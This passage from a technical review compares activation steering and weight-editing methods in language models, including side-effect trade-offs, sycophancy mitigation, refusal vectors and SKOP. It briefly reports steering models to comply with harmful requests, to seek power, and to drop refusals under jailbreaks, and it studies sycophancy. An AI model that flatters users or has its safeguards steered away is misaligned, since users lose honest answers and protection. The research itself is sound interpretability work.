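A small edit may have little effect if it is in the wrong place. AlphaEdit, another baseline, changes one MLP layer a third of the way through the model and protects the responses to harmless prompts. It raised LLaMA-2's refusal rate only from 49.9% to 50.3%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the protection, but the location could also explain it, because their own safety edits were mostly in late attention heads.

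### Three differences in one comparison

The ordinary steering baseline adds a fixed vector after every attention and MLP layer. Steer2Edit changes fewer components in most cases, makes the change depend on the input, and stores it in the weights.

The last difference has no effect on the text by itself. Code that computed $\Delta W_i h_i$ and added it to the component's output at every token would give the same replies, apart from rounding. The reverse also works, since a fixed vector can go into a model permanently as a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes activation steering as a change to the bias alone, and LoRA as a change to the weight matrix. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a similar correspondence between fine-tuned weights and trained changes to activations. The combinations are:

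| | Added while the model runs | Stored in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Same push for every input | Ordinary steering | Added bias |
| Push depends on the input | Scaling a head's output, or steering only when a detector fires | Steer2Edit |

Storing the edit in the weights adds no computation at run time, but an operator can't adjust the edit for each user, and it acts on the prompt as well as the reply.

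Input dependence is more likely to affect the trade-off. The closest test of this is the last row of the ablation table, which keeps the same components and edit sizes but makes the push nearly constant. LLaMA-2 refused about as often, but its accuracy fell from 28.0% to 21.8%. Qwen's accuracy fell by 28 points and its reasoning became slightly shorter, while Gemma hardly changed. This suggests that acting only where a component is already active can prevent damage. But the test doesn't fully isolate input dependence, because using the average input as defined would also reverse the typical push in components with negative alignment.

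The comparison with ITI leaves the same question open. Both methods edit selected components, but they select different ones and change them in different ways. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not hold the selection fixed. Applying a fixed vector and an input-dependent edit to the same heads, at matched accuracy, would separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the selection.

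### Retraining selected heads against sycophancy

Training is another way to edit weights. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, developed pinpoint tuning to stop models from abandoning correct answers when a user objects. The method finds the heads responsible for this behaviour, trains their weights and freezes the rest of the model. Genadi and colleagues later steered the same behaviour through attention heads.

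To rank the heads, Chen and colleagues took dialogues in which the user says "I don't think that's right" and replaced one head's output with the output it produces when the user agrees. They kept every other head's output unchanged, so the score measured only the head's direct effect on whether the reply began with an apology. As they knocked out the top-ranked heads in Llama-2-13B-Chat, the model's rate of apologising fell from 100% to 18%.

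They then trained the top 64 heads, about 4% of the total, on dialogues in which the assistant defends right answers and corrects wrong ones. For comparison, they trained the whole model on the same dialogues, and also tried LoRA and a method that randomly discards most of the changes from full fine-tuning. StrategyQA tests reasoning with general knowledge:

| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Correct answers kept | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
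|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.9% | 64.2% | 33.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.1% | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Pinpoint tuning | 86.7% | 65.3% | 35.5% |
| LoRA across the network | 79.7% | 66.0% | 37.9% |
| Full fine-tuning, 98.7% of changes discarded | 84.3% | 61.0% | 26.9% |
| LoRA in the selected heads | 86.2% | 66.7% | 36.9% |

Pinpoint tuning matched full fine-tuning on the target without its side effects. Its advantage was even larger in the accuracy of final answers. Accuracy after the challenge rose from 30.3% to 47.6% with pinpoint tuning, but only to 32.1% with full fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning made the model worse at answering in the first place. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, full fine-tuning reduced the StrategyQA score from 65.8% to 8.2%, while pinpoint tuning raised it slightly.

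However, the number of changed weights doesn't explain these results. The version that discarded 98.7% of the changes altered as many weights as pinpoint tuning, but it multiplied the rest by about 78 and did nearly as much damage as full fine-tuning. LoRA changed the whole network and did no damage on these two tests.

The choice of heads also mattered less than the main result suggests. Training 64 random heads raised the share of correct answers kept to 74.1% on average, and this gain was about four-fifths of the gain from training the selected heads. Accuracy after the challenge was 45.9% with the random heads and 47.6% with the selected ones. Chen and colleagues didn't report GSM8K or StrategyQA results for the random heads, so the side effects of a poor selection are unknown.

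On Qwen models, pinpoint tuning mostly lost its side-effect advantage. Full fine-tuning of Qwen-14B raised the share of correct answers kept from 43.4% to 81.3%, and its GSM8K score fell by only 0.2 points. Pinpoint tuning kept 86.5% of correct answers but lost 1.4 points on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen's original training made it more robust. The learning rate may also explain the result, because they fine-tuned the full Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B models at a tenth of the rate they used for the smaller Llama models and Mistral. If full fine-tuning damaged Llama and Mistral because it changed the weights too much, a lower learning rate might have closed much of the gap.

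Even the successful edit had a narrow effect on sycophancy. In a separate test, Llama-2-13B picked answers that matched the user's stated opinions 83.5% of the time before pinpoint tuning and 81.3% afterwards. Full fine-tuning did little better, at 80.7%.

### Later work on pinpoint tuning

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) repeated the method as a baseline, training 32 of a model's 576 heads. Setting those heads to zero left sycophancy at 43%, compared with 59% for 32 random heads, which supports the ranking. After training, sycophancy fell from 24% to 3% on one test and from 26.6% to 19.0% on another, though the second drop could be chance. Training also disrupted the format of the replies at first, so the evaluation could read only 37 of 100 answers at the first checkpoint and 68 at the second.

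*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) fine-tunes only selected MLP neurons instead of heads. It finds them by training a probe on sparse-autoencoder features to predict sycophancy, then tracing the probe's weights back to individual neurons. Selecting individual neurons could avoid a problem in the original study, where training one whole MLP layer alongside the 64 heads lowered the accuracy of first answers from 47.0% to 43.6%.

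Retraining a head can change everything it writes, which is risky if the head serves several functions. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) notes that the heads it studies may overlap with those that select the letter in multiple-choice questions, and cites work in which different modes of sycophancy share most of their heads. Steer2Edit changes a head's output along only one direction, which could help with such heads, but it would not protect a behaviour whose own direction overlaps with the steering vector.

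## Do side effects grow with the breadth of the intervention?

Side effects often grow when an edit covers more of the model, but in most experiments the wider edit also pushes the model harder overall. If researchers lower the strength to compensate, a wide edit can do less damage than a narrow one. Which edit does better depends largely on how many of the edited parts help produce the target behaviour.

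### Dimensions

Feng and colleagues tested breadth with AUSteer, their method for scaling single dimensions. They steered LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on COPA, a set of 500 questions that each offer two possible causes or effects of an event, and increased the number of dimensions step by step:

| Dimensions steered | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.8% | 354 |
| Under 100 | 82.8% | 414 |
| 200 | 77.2% | 386 |
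| 500 | 73.2% | 366 |
| 1,000 | 70.8% | 354 |
| 3,000 | 70.6% | 353 |
| 5,000 | 70.4% | 352 |
| 10,000 | 70.4% | 352 |

The researchers conclude that steering more than 5,000 dimensions is worse than not steering, but the scores differ by only two questions. They also steered all 131,072 dimensions and found no setting that beat the unsteered model.

The table shows that the benefit disappears with wider edits, but it doesn't show that side effects grow. On COPA, the best narrow edits used strengths of 20 to 50, which multiply an activation many times over. Applying those strengths to 10,000 dimensions would probably wreck the model and lower its score to about 50%, the result of guessing between two options. The wide edits scored a steady 70%, which suggests that they used a much lower strength and barely changed the answers. Feng and colleagues mention searching over settings for the edit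 to all dimensions, but not for the sizes in between.

AUSteer's rule for setting strength also puts wide edits at a disadvantage. It sets the push on each dimension by multiplying the overall strength by the share of example pairs in which that dimension moves in its more common direction. A dimension unrelated to the task moves each way about half the time, so it still gets about half the push of a perfectly consistent one. When an edit covers thousands of dimensions, most of the total push therefore goes to irrelevant ones. Breadth would be tested more fairly with a rule that gave those dimensions almost no push.

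Feng and colleagues also tried weakening the least useful dimensions instead of amplifying the best ones. They varied the share of dimensions weakened from none to 99.95%, and the best settings raised accuracy on all three tests, for example from 70.52% to 73.36% on BoolQ, the yes/no test. They don't report how many dimensions those settings weakened, so we can't tell from this result whether a gentle edit to most of the network can help.

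Cheng and colleagues started with a full-width refusal vector and used their patching results to decide which dimensions to keep. They could set up to 85–96% of the dimensions to zero and still keep most of the vector's effect. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, such as that of Qwen 3 8B, this would leave roughly 160 to 610. The vectors they made by different methods also shared a small set of important dimensions.

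The discarded numbers could still be harmless. If they act like the random vectors that Ong and colleagues tested, the shorter vector will have about the same side effects as the full one.

### Attention heads

Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B to stand by its correct answers, varying both the number of heads and the steering strength. Accuracy before the user's challenge stayed fairly stable across most combinations. KL divergence from the unsteered model rose with strength, whether the edit reduced sycophancy or increased it. They don't discuss whether the number of heads also affected the divergence.

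A grid like this can separate breadth from strength if one compares the right cells. If every head's output varies by about the same amount, the earlier calculation for 50 and 1,000 heads gives, for $k$ heads at strength α,

$$\text{total push} = \alpha\sqrt{k}$$

Steering 16 heads at α = 20 and steering 64 heads at α = 10 both give a total push of 80, so comparing them would test the effect of breadth. At a fixed α, going from 16 heads to 64 would also double the total push.

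The earlier results from Li and colleagues and from Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that a weak edit to every attention head can disturb a model less than a strong edit to a few, though in LLaMA-7B the weak edit also gave less control.

### Layers

The clearest sign of damage from breadth comes from a test on MLP layers. Genadi and colleagues steered one, two or four of these layers in Llama-3.2-3B against sycophancy, using α = −10 in each:

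| MLP layers steered | First answer correct | Correct after challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.8% | 37.2% |
| 1 | 51.8% | 41.5% |
| 2 | 49.4% | 38.4% |
| 4 | 41.5% | 36.0% |

Steering one layer helped without harming the model's first answers, which it gave before the user had objected to anything. Steering four layers lowered the accuracy of those answers by about 10 points. Steering several layers also made the text unstable, producing fragments such as "Einstein, but Einstein...".

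Steering four layers, the widest edit, shrank the gap between the two accuracies from 14.6 points without steering to 5.5 points, mainly by making the first answers worse. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that the widest edit worked best.

Because α stayed the same in each layer, the four-layer edit also made four pushes instead of one. Each push stays in the residual stream and adds to the later ones. If the four have equal length, their total is four times as long as a single push when they point the same way, and twice as long when they are at right angles to each other. Steering four layers at α = −2.5, or one layer at α = −40, would help show whether the damage came from the number of layers or the size of the push.

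A trained method gave the opposite result. PSR, which *Steer Like the LLM* introduced, learns a steering direction and a gate that sets how hard to push at each token. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared a version that steers every layer of Gemma-2-2B-it with one that steers only layer 20. The task was to work a given concept into the replies, and a judge model scored concept use, relevance to the instruction and fluency from 0 to 2. The table gives the changes from the unsteered model:

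| | All layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|
| English: gain in concept use | 1.31 | 0.78 |
| English: loss of relevance | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| English: loss of fluency | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Other languages: gain in concept use | 1.34 | 0.66 |
| Other languages: loss of relevance | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Other languages: loss of fluency | 0.05 | 0.34 |

In English, the all-layer version produced more of the target effect and less of both side effects, so the two versions can be compared without matching them at equal control. In the other languages (Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish), it lost slightly more relevance but still did much better on concept use and fluency.

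The difference in strength probably explains part of this. Yang and colleagues chose the strength with the best combined score for each version, which was 2 for all layers and 4 for one layer. The single-layer version had to make its whole change in one layer, while the all-layer version could make a smaller change in each.

Both versions have a gate, so the gate alone can't explain the difference between them. But training may make the all-layer edit safe, because the edit can be trained to push weakly on layers where a strong push would do harm. Adding an ordinary difference-in-means vector to every layer at equal strength doesn't allow this adjustment. The comparison also covers only 50 concepts and one model.

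### Token positions

Most steering code adds the vector at every generated token. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) instead started at the last token of the prompt and stopped after one or a few tokens, a method they call prefix steering.

They varied how long they steered OLMo 3 7B with a vector for refusing harmful requests. For each duration they tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and chose the one that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the model's normal score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Steering for a short time gave most of the control that steering throughout the reply did. Steering for longer added a modest amount of control but reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy more.

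Zhu and Zhu also tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on five tasks: safety, sentiment, politeness and two rules for formatting answers to mathematics problems. They used both additive steering and COAST, the rotation method from Nguyen and colleagues. Steering for one or five tokens generally preserved more accuracy than steering throughout. Steering for five tokens tended to give more control than steering for one, but lower accuracy. Steering throughout sometimes gave the most control.

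An edit at one position can affect a whole reply. In one example, steering the last prompt token made the model begin its reply with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. A refusal is the natural continuation of "Sorry", and later tokens can attend to both that word and the edited activation. The formatting tasks show that the effect can last, because the required format appears only at the end of the reply, after the model has worked through the problem. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't separate the effect of the edited activation from the effect of the words that followed it.

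They also asked when steering existing tokens can imitate a prompt. An extra prompt token changes an attention head's output because later positions attend to it. Under certain conditions, adding the right vector to one existing token produces exactly the same output. The vector changes both how much attention that token gets and what it contributes.

The proof that steering can match the effect of a prompt covers one attention head, with the rest of the context held fixed. The match depends on the head's query vector, which changes from token to token. With one prompt token and one steered token, changes to the query can break the match along at most two directions, so if the query has 128 numbers, at least 126 directions of change are harmless. Steering more tokens with the same vector can add directions that break the match. In measurements on OLMo 3 7B, the error tended to grow with the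 number of steered tokens, so steering more tokens can imitate a prompt less closely.

The choice of strengths may have favoured short edits. Each strength was ten times the last, so if steering throughout worked best at 0.3, the search would have missed that strength. The side-effect tests also measured accuracy on knowledge or mathematics questions, so they would not detect it if a refusal vector that acts on only one token made the model refuse harmless requests.

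### Breadth and total strength

Zhu and Zhu also derived how much stronger a one-token edit must be to replace an edit to many tokens. Let $w_i$ be a head's attention weight on position $i$ and $W_V$ its value matrix. If the weights stay fixed, adding $\lambda r$ at every position in a set $S$ changes the head's output by

$$\lambda\Big(\sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big)\, W_V r$$

Adding $\beta r$ at only one position $j$ changes it by $\beta\, w_j W_V r$. The two changes are equal when

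$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i}{w_j}$$

If 128 tokens are each steered at a strength of 0.1 and a head attends to all of them equally, steering one token at 12.8 has the same effect on that head. If that token receives a quarter of the attention on the group, a strength of 0.4 is enough. In an experiment with 128 tokens at 0.1, steering one token at the predicted strength matched the effect of steering the group more closely than any other strength tested. The match is only approximate because steering also changes the keys, and therefore the attention weights.

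A perfect match would do little to reduce side effects, because it would copy the side effects that pass through that head along with the target effect. Prefix steering's advantage must therefore come from the places where the match fails. Steering throughout the reply also changes each new token's own stream, including at tokens where the model is doing arithmetic or recalling a date. A one-token edit doesn't change those activations directly.

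In AUSteer too, broader interventions seem to need less strength. For one of the three main models, the best setting with two dimensions used a strength of 100, those with 16 dimensions used 15 to 50, and those with 50 to 100 dimensions used 8 to 15. These settings come from different tasks, and the other two models show the pattern weakly or not at all. But the pattern is consistent with each task needing a roughly fixed total amount of steering. If so, a sweep that adds dimensions, layers or tokens without lowering the strength would soon exceed that amount.

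### Target effect and damage as strength grows

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derived that the target effect should grow linearly with steering strength at first, while the loss of helpfulness should grow with the square of the strength.

They score the target behaviour from −1, if every reply is bad, to +1, if every reply is good. With an unsteered score of $B_0$, the steered score is at least

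$$B(\alpha) \ge \tanh\big(\Delta\lambda\,\alpha + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0\big)$$

Here λ is how far the final layer moves per unit of strength, and Δ is how well that movement separates good replies from bad ones. The tanh curve is nearly straight in the middle and levels off near +1, where there is little left to improve.

Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. If it starts at $P_0$, then with high probability it is at most

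$$P(\alpha) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1 - P_0)\,\kappa\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda\sigma\beta\,\alpha)^2\right)}$$

The constant σ measures how strongly the push disturbs the scores of possible answers. β depends on the question, and κ, which is at most 1, sets how tight the limit is.

The square comes from assuming that steering pushes the scores of unrelated answers up and down at random. These pushes average to zero, but softmax exponentiates the scores, so raising one wrong answer's score adds more weight than lowering another's by the same amount removes. Suppose two wrong answers each have a score of 0, and so a combined weight of 2. Raising one by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 gives $e^{0.5} + e^{-0.5} \approx 2.26$, while moving them by 1 gives about 3.09. Doubling the push therefore roughly quadruples the extra weight on wrong answers, from 0.26 to 1.09.

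The next table treats both limits as exact and sets κ to 1. It uses values of 0.5 for both $\Delta\lambda$ and $\lambda\sigma\beta$, which are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues fitted to their data. The starting values are invented:

| Strength | Target behaviour | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

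Increasing the steering strength from 1 to 2 doubles the gain in the target behaviour but nearly quadruples the loss of accuracy. The loss is therefore relatively small under weak steering but soon outweighs the gain as strength increases.

Wolf and colleagues tested the predicted curves on Llama 2 13B and its chat version, using vectors for harmful and racist behaviour. In each case, a strength of 2.5 was enough to move the behaviour score from negative to positive, with a moderate loss on MMLU. Scores on a programming test also peaked near zero strength and fell roughly quadratically from there. The results support the shape of the curves better than their exact scale, since the fitted values of $\Delta\lambda$ were 0.5 to 3 but direct measurement gave 0.1 to 0.4.

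Steering more layers at the same strength usually raises λ, because more pushes reach the final layer. In both formulas, λ appears only in the product $\lambda\alpha$, so doubling λ by steering more layers moves the model along the same trade-off curve as doubling α. In this theory, a wider edit improves or worsens the trade-off only if it changes the direction of the final push so that Δ changes relative to σ.

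The assumption of random damage is most plausible for questions unrelated to the target. For related behaviours, a steering vector may push consistently one way, and the side effect would then start out linear. Yang and colleagues found signs of such a consistent push. Weak steering sometimes improved scores other than the target, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement, whereas purely random damage would not depend on the vector's sign.

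### A toy model with 32 heads

When damage grows with the square of a push's size, spreading an edit across heads can reduce it. Two half-size pushes in separate heads do half the damage of one full push, because $2 \times (1/2)^2 = 1/2$. But spreading also wastes part of the edit on heads that don't help. The following toy model, which is not fitted to any data, shows when each effect matters more.

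A layer has 32 heads. Head $i$ receives an edit of size $a_i$, and each unit of edit produces $g_i$ units of the target effect. Damage is the sum of the squared edits:

$$\text{target effect} = \sum_{i=1}^{32} g_i a_i, \qquad \text{damage} = \sum_{i=1}^{32} a_i^2$$

Suppose a total effect of 3 makes the assistant funny enough. In a concentrated case, three heads have $g = 1$ and the other 29 have $g = 0.05$. Steering only the three heads with $g = 1$ requires an edit of 1 in each and does 3 units of damage. Steering all 32 equally requires an edit of $3/4.45 \approx 0.67$ in each and does 14.5 units of damage.

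In a spread-out case, all 32 heads have $g = 1$. Steering three of them still does 3 units of damage, but steering all 32 requires an edit of only 0.09 in each and does 0.28 units. The table adds two other sizes of edit, taking the most useful heads first:

| Heads steered equally | Damage, three useful heads | Damage, 32 useful heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 0.9 |
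| 32 | 14.5 | 0.28 |

An edit can be too narrow as well as too wide. Even in the concentrated case, steering one head does three times as much damage as steering three heads, because the whole push is applied to that one head.

The model also gives a rule for whether to add another head. If $k$ heads share equal edits and their gains add up to $G$, a new head reduces the damage when its gain is more than

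$$G\left(\sqrt{\frac{k+1}{k}} - 1\right)$$

For three heads with $g = 1$, a new head needs a gain above 0.46 to be worth including. With more heads, this threshold approaches half the average gain. A head whose gain is well below average can therefore still be worth including, but one with a gain of 0.05 isn't.

In the concentrated case, most of the harm comes from pushing every head equally. The least damaging edit pushes each head in proportion to its gain, and its damage is $9 / \sum g_i^2$. With three useful heads, that is 2.93, slightly less than the 3 units from steering those heads alone. This edit changes all 32 heads, but it moves the other 29 by only about 0.05. If the pushes are proportioned this way, adding heads never increases the damage in this model.

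The model assumes that damage in different heads adds up separately. If every head pushes the same unrelated behaviour in the same direction, the damage is closer to $(\sum a_i)^2$. In the spread-out case, that gives 9 whether the edit covers three heads or all 32, so spreading it does not reduce the damage. If the unwanted pushes cancel, spreading the edit reduces damage even more than the table shows.

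### Which results fit the toy model?

The model predicts that, at a fixed strength per component, damage rises with breadth even when every component is useful. With an edit of 1 per head, steering three heads does 3 units of damage and steering 32 does 32. The sweep over MLP layers matches this prediction, but it has too few data points to rule out other explanations. The damage from removing Steer2Edit's threshold also matches. In both cases, the wider edit probably pushed the language model well past the point of best control.

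Under the model, the best breadth should depend on the behaviour when methods are compared at a similar level of control. Personality traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B seem to be concentrated in a few heads, since Izawa and colleagues usually got a better trade-off by steering three heads than by steering the layer's whole attention output. Naming a country's capital in Mistral-7B-v0.3 seems to involve many more heads, because Da Silva and colleagues found that the function vector kept improving until it included 512 of them. They measured only the target effect, though, so we don't know whether using more heads also reduced side effects.

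Results on trained and calculated edits fit the idea that weighting components by their usefulness helps. Steer2Edit worked much better when it gave each selected component its own strength than when it used a hard cut-off. The all-layer version of PSR could learn where to steer and how strongly. AUSteer's strength rule hardly distinguishes useful dimensions from useless ones, so the model would predict poor results when AUSteer covers thousands of dimensions.

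Prefix steering makes sense only if some token positions are much more useful to steer than others. If a push had the same effect at every token and the damage from each push added up independently, the least damaging edit would be a very weak push at all of them. But the last prompt token has unusual influence, because it determines the first word of the reply and every later token can attend to it. Ordinary steering also adds the same vector at each token, so its unwanted effects are more likely to accumulate than to cancel.

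The toy model also assumes that equal pushes do equal damage in every head, which is unlikely to be true. Nguyen and colleagues argued that equal pushes in different directions do different amounts of damage. If the damage from an edit in head $i$ is $c_i a_i^2$, the best push is proportional to $g_i / c_i$. A head with a large effect on humour should then get only a gentle push if the model also relies on it for dates.

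Spreading the edit no longer helps if damage grows linearly with the size of the push, as it may for behaviours closely related to the target. Suppose heads A and B each have $g = 1$, but each unit of edit makes the model 0.1 units more flattering through head A and 0.5 units through head B. A target effect of 3 then adds 0.3 units of flattery through head A alone, 0.9 through an equal split and 1.5 through head B alone. The least damaging edit uses only the head that adds the least flattery per unit of humour. Narrow edits should therefore help most with side effects such as flattery or lost refusals, but the sweeps over dimensions, heads and tokens mainly measured accuracy and divergence from the unsteered model.

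## Can other methods reduce side effects without narrowing the site?

Several methods reduce side effects by changing the steering vector or varying its strength, without steering fewer components. One removes the part of the vector that disrupts attention. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it kept almost all of the control and recovered most of the lost accuracy. Another adjusts the strength at every token and did little damage to factual knowledge, even though it steered every layer. But in a comparison of 23 methods, any form of activation steering that gave more control than a good prompt also caused more side effects.

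### Removing the part that disrupts attention

Steering a head's query vector can draw attention away from the few "focus tokens" that a task depends on, such as the price in a word problem. Luo and colleagues designed key-orthogonal projection, or SKOP, to prevent this. If $a$ is a focus token and $b$ is one of the other tokens, adding $\lambda r$ to the query changes the gap between their attention scores by

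$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d'}}\,\langle r,\; k_a - k_b\rangle$$

The gap stays the same if $r$ is at right angles to the difference between the two keys. Avoiding every such difference could leave little of the vector, so SKOP avoids only the largest ones:

1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary examples. For each head, split the tokens into a focus set that receives 80% of the attention and the rest.
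2. Collect the differences between focus keys and other keys, and find the smallest set of directions that accounts for 90% of their total squared size.
3. Subtract the part of $r$ that lies along those directions. If the columns of $U$ are the directions, the new vector is $\tilde r = r - UU^\top r$.
4. Rank the heads by how strongly $r$ disturbs the gaps, and use $\tilde r$ in the top 20%. The other heads keep the original vector.

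For example, let $r$ be (3, 4), and suppose the keys of focus tokens differ from the other keys only along the first axis, by 2. The original vector changes each gap by 6, before scaling. The projected vector is (0, 4), which leaves every gap unchanged and is four-fifths as long as the original.

In the main test, Luo and colleagues set each method to the strength that gave the most target behaviour. A judge model scored power-seeking from 1 to 4. The last column is the average of four tests of instruction following, science, common sense and arithmetic:

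| Method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Power-seeking | TruthfulQA | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| CAA, residual stream | 2.49 | 76.8 | 20.3 |
| ITI, all head outputs | 2.59 | 66.8 | 26.4 |
| SADI, selected numbers in head outputs | 2.58 | 75.9 | 45.4 |
| Query vector | 2.55 | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| Query vector with SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 55.5 |

The projection barely reduced control and more than doubled accuracy on the other tasks, but that accuracy was still 7% below the unsteered model's on Llama and 12% below on Gemma-9B-IT.

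SADI's result supports narrow edits. SADI steers the same site as ITI but changes only selected numbers within it. It kept far more accuracy than ITI, scored higher on TruthfulQA and produced almost the same amount of power-seeking. SADI also adapts the edit to each input, so the selection may not explain all of the improvement. It scored 10 points higher than SKOP on TruthfulQA but 10 points lower on the other tasks, so neither method is clearly better on these tests.

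SKOP also helped with long texts. In one test, Llama had to find a planted fact while a steering vector pushed it to put its reply in quotation marks. With 16,000 tokens of text, the unsteered model found the fact 97.8% of the time, compared with 72.6% under the ordinary query vector and 88.2% under the SKOP vector. The SKOP vector also produced the quotation marks more often, in 71.6% of replies against 36.4%, though the ordinary vector produced them slightly more often on short texts. The test covered only one model and one formatting rule.

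Calibration takes less than five minutes on one GPU, and steering then needs one extra matrix multiplication for each projected head. Overlap between the calibration text and the four tests doesn't explain the result, although both included arithmetic problems from GSM8K. When Luo and colleagues steered for truthfulness and calibrated only on instruction-following text, accuracy on the other tasks was still 52.4%. The choice of text does matter, since calibrating only on reading comprehension gave 42.7%.

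The same idea would be harder to apply to the residual stream, because a vector there affects the queries of every later head, and each head has its own directions to avoid. In Gemma-9B-IT, SKOP removed 44 directions per head to cover 90% of the key differences. If those directions didn't overlap between heads, protecting 82 heads would use up all 3,584 dimensions of the stream.

### Finding the least disruptive edit

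COAST, the method from Nguyen and colleagues, starts with how far the activation should point towards the target and looks for the least damaging way to get there. Let $h$ be the activation and $d$ the target direction, both scaled to length one. COAST looks for the new activation $x$ that solves

$$\min_x\,(x-h)^\top\Sigma\,(x-h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x\rVert = 1,\;\; d^\top x = \alpha$$

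Here α is the required cosine similarity with the target, not the steering strength, and Σ is the penalty matrix described earlier. The search moves in small steps among the activations that meet both conditions, each in the direction that reduces the damage fastest. COAST then restores the activation's original length.

Suppose an activation has three axes, for humour, wordiness and dates, and that a change in dates costs 16 times as much as an equal change in wordiness. Both edits in this invented example reach the required humour of 0.6:

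| | Humour | Wordiness | Dates | Off-target damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | |
| Direct rotation towards humour | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Least damaging edit | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.07 |

The direct rotation shrinks wordiness and dates by the same proportion. The better edit makes room for humour almost entirely by reducing wordiness.

Nguyen and colleagues report that COAST gives up to 20% higher accuracy than adding a vector, at the same success rate in getting a model to comply with harmful requests. The extra computation slowed the model by only 0.9% to 4%. However, direct rotation kept about as much accuracy as COAST in their tests, so much of the gain over adding a vector may come from preserving the activation's length. They also claim that COAST steers more successfully than direct rotation, which would be a benefit of using Σ.

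The penalty is adjustable, so an operator could in principle penalize changes to refusal more heavily than other changes. This might help limit the loss of safeguards under jailbreaks.

### Varying the strength with context

A fixed vector pushes just as hard when the assistant is already joking as when its reply is plain. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, train a gate to set the strength. At each layer ℓ and token, the gate reads the residual stream and computes

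$$\alpha_\ell = w_\ell^\top h_\ell + b_\ell, \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha_\ell d_\ell$$

The direction $d_\ell$ is an ordinary difference-in-means vector, scaled to length one. Training changes only $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, using examples of the desired replies. For humour, a trained gate might apply a strength of 5 on a plain sentence and 1 in the middle of a joke. The training objective also includes a penalty that keeps the gates near a constant strength known to work well, because otherwise they can end up steering very weakly or not at all.

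Gurgurov and colleagues compared gated steering with constant-strength steering on nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They steered the models towards nine languages and 14 behaviours, such as being funny, serious, formal or toxic. The score combined success on the target with whether the reply still answered the question. Gated steering scored higher on every model, by 1.3 to 21.9 points.

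They also measured general knowledge and reasoning in two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, which averaged 70.7% without steering:

| Accuracy when steering towards | Constant strength | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| One language or behaviour | 62.3% | 68.1% |
| A language and a behaviour | 41.6% | 63.9% |
| A language and two behaviours | 39.2% | 61.2% |

For a single target, gates reduced the accuracy loss from 8.4 points to 2.6. These edits covered every layer and the full width of the residual stream, so even a very broad edit can leave knowledge mostly intact if its strength is well controlled. The edits could still have damaged the generated text or the model's safeguards, which knowledge tests don't measure.

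Context may not explain the whole gain. The constant-strength baseline used one strength for all layers, while each gate has its own $b_\ell$. The gates could therefore improve on the baseline by learning to steer more strongly in the layers where steering works best, even if their outputs didn't depend on context.

Gates for steering a language and a behaviour at the same time work better when trained together, but each new combination then needs its own training run. Gates trained separately scored 64.8 on average across such pairs, because each received activations that the other had already changed. Training them together raised the average to 82.5.

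### Starting with cleaner activations

Another option is to improve the vector before applying it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* reports that cleaner source activations give a better vector. Selecting heads is one way to get cleaner activations, because the vector then comes only from those heads.

Using more examples to compute a steering vector reduces the error caused by random differences between them, and four times as many examples roughly halves it. But extra examples don't remove a consistent difference between the two groups being compared, such as a difference in length. Yang and colleagues found that difference-in-means reached a fairly large share of its full effect on Gemma-2-9B-it with only a few examples, so adding more data is unlikely to make it a strong method.

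### Comparing 23 methods

Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, a set of 15 measures for comparing steering methods. One measures the target effect, and eleven measure side effects. These cover relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, jailbreaks and needless refusals. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples.

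They tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, including prompting and fine-tuning. Most methods had to work each of 500 concepts into replies, after training on 72 pairs of replies per concept. Methods that steer a single site did so at layer 20 of the residual stream. Yang and colleagues ran each adjustable method at many strengths and plotted the target effect against the average side effect:

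$$\text{average side effect} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{\text{loss on measure } j}{\text{range of measure } j}$$

The main baseline was a prompt that another language model wrote for each concept. No activation steering method, at any tested strength, both increased concept use more than this prompt and had a smaller average side effect. A-PSR, the version of PSR that steers all layers, came closest. It raised concept use by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

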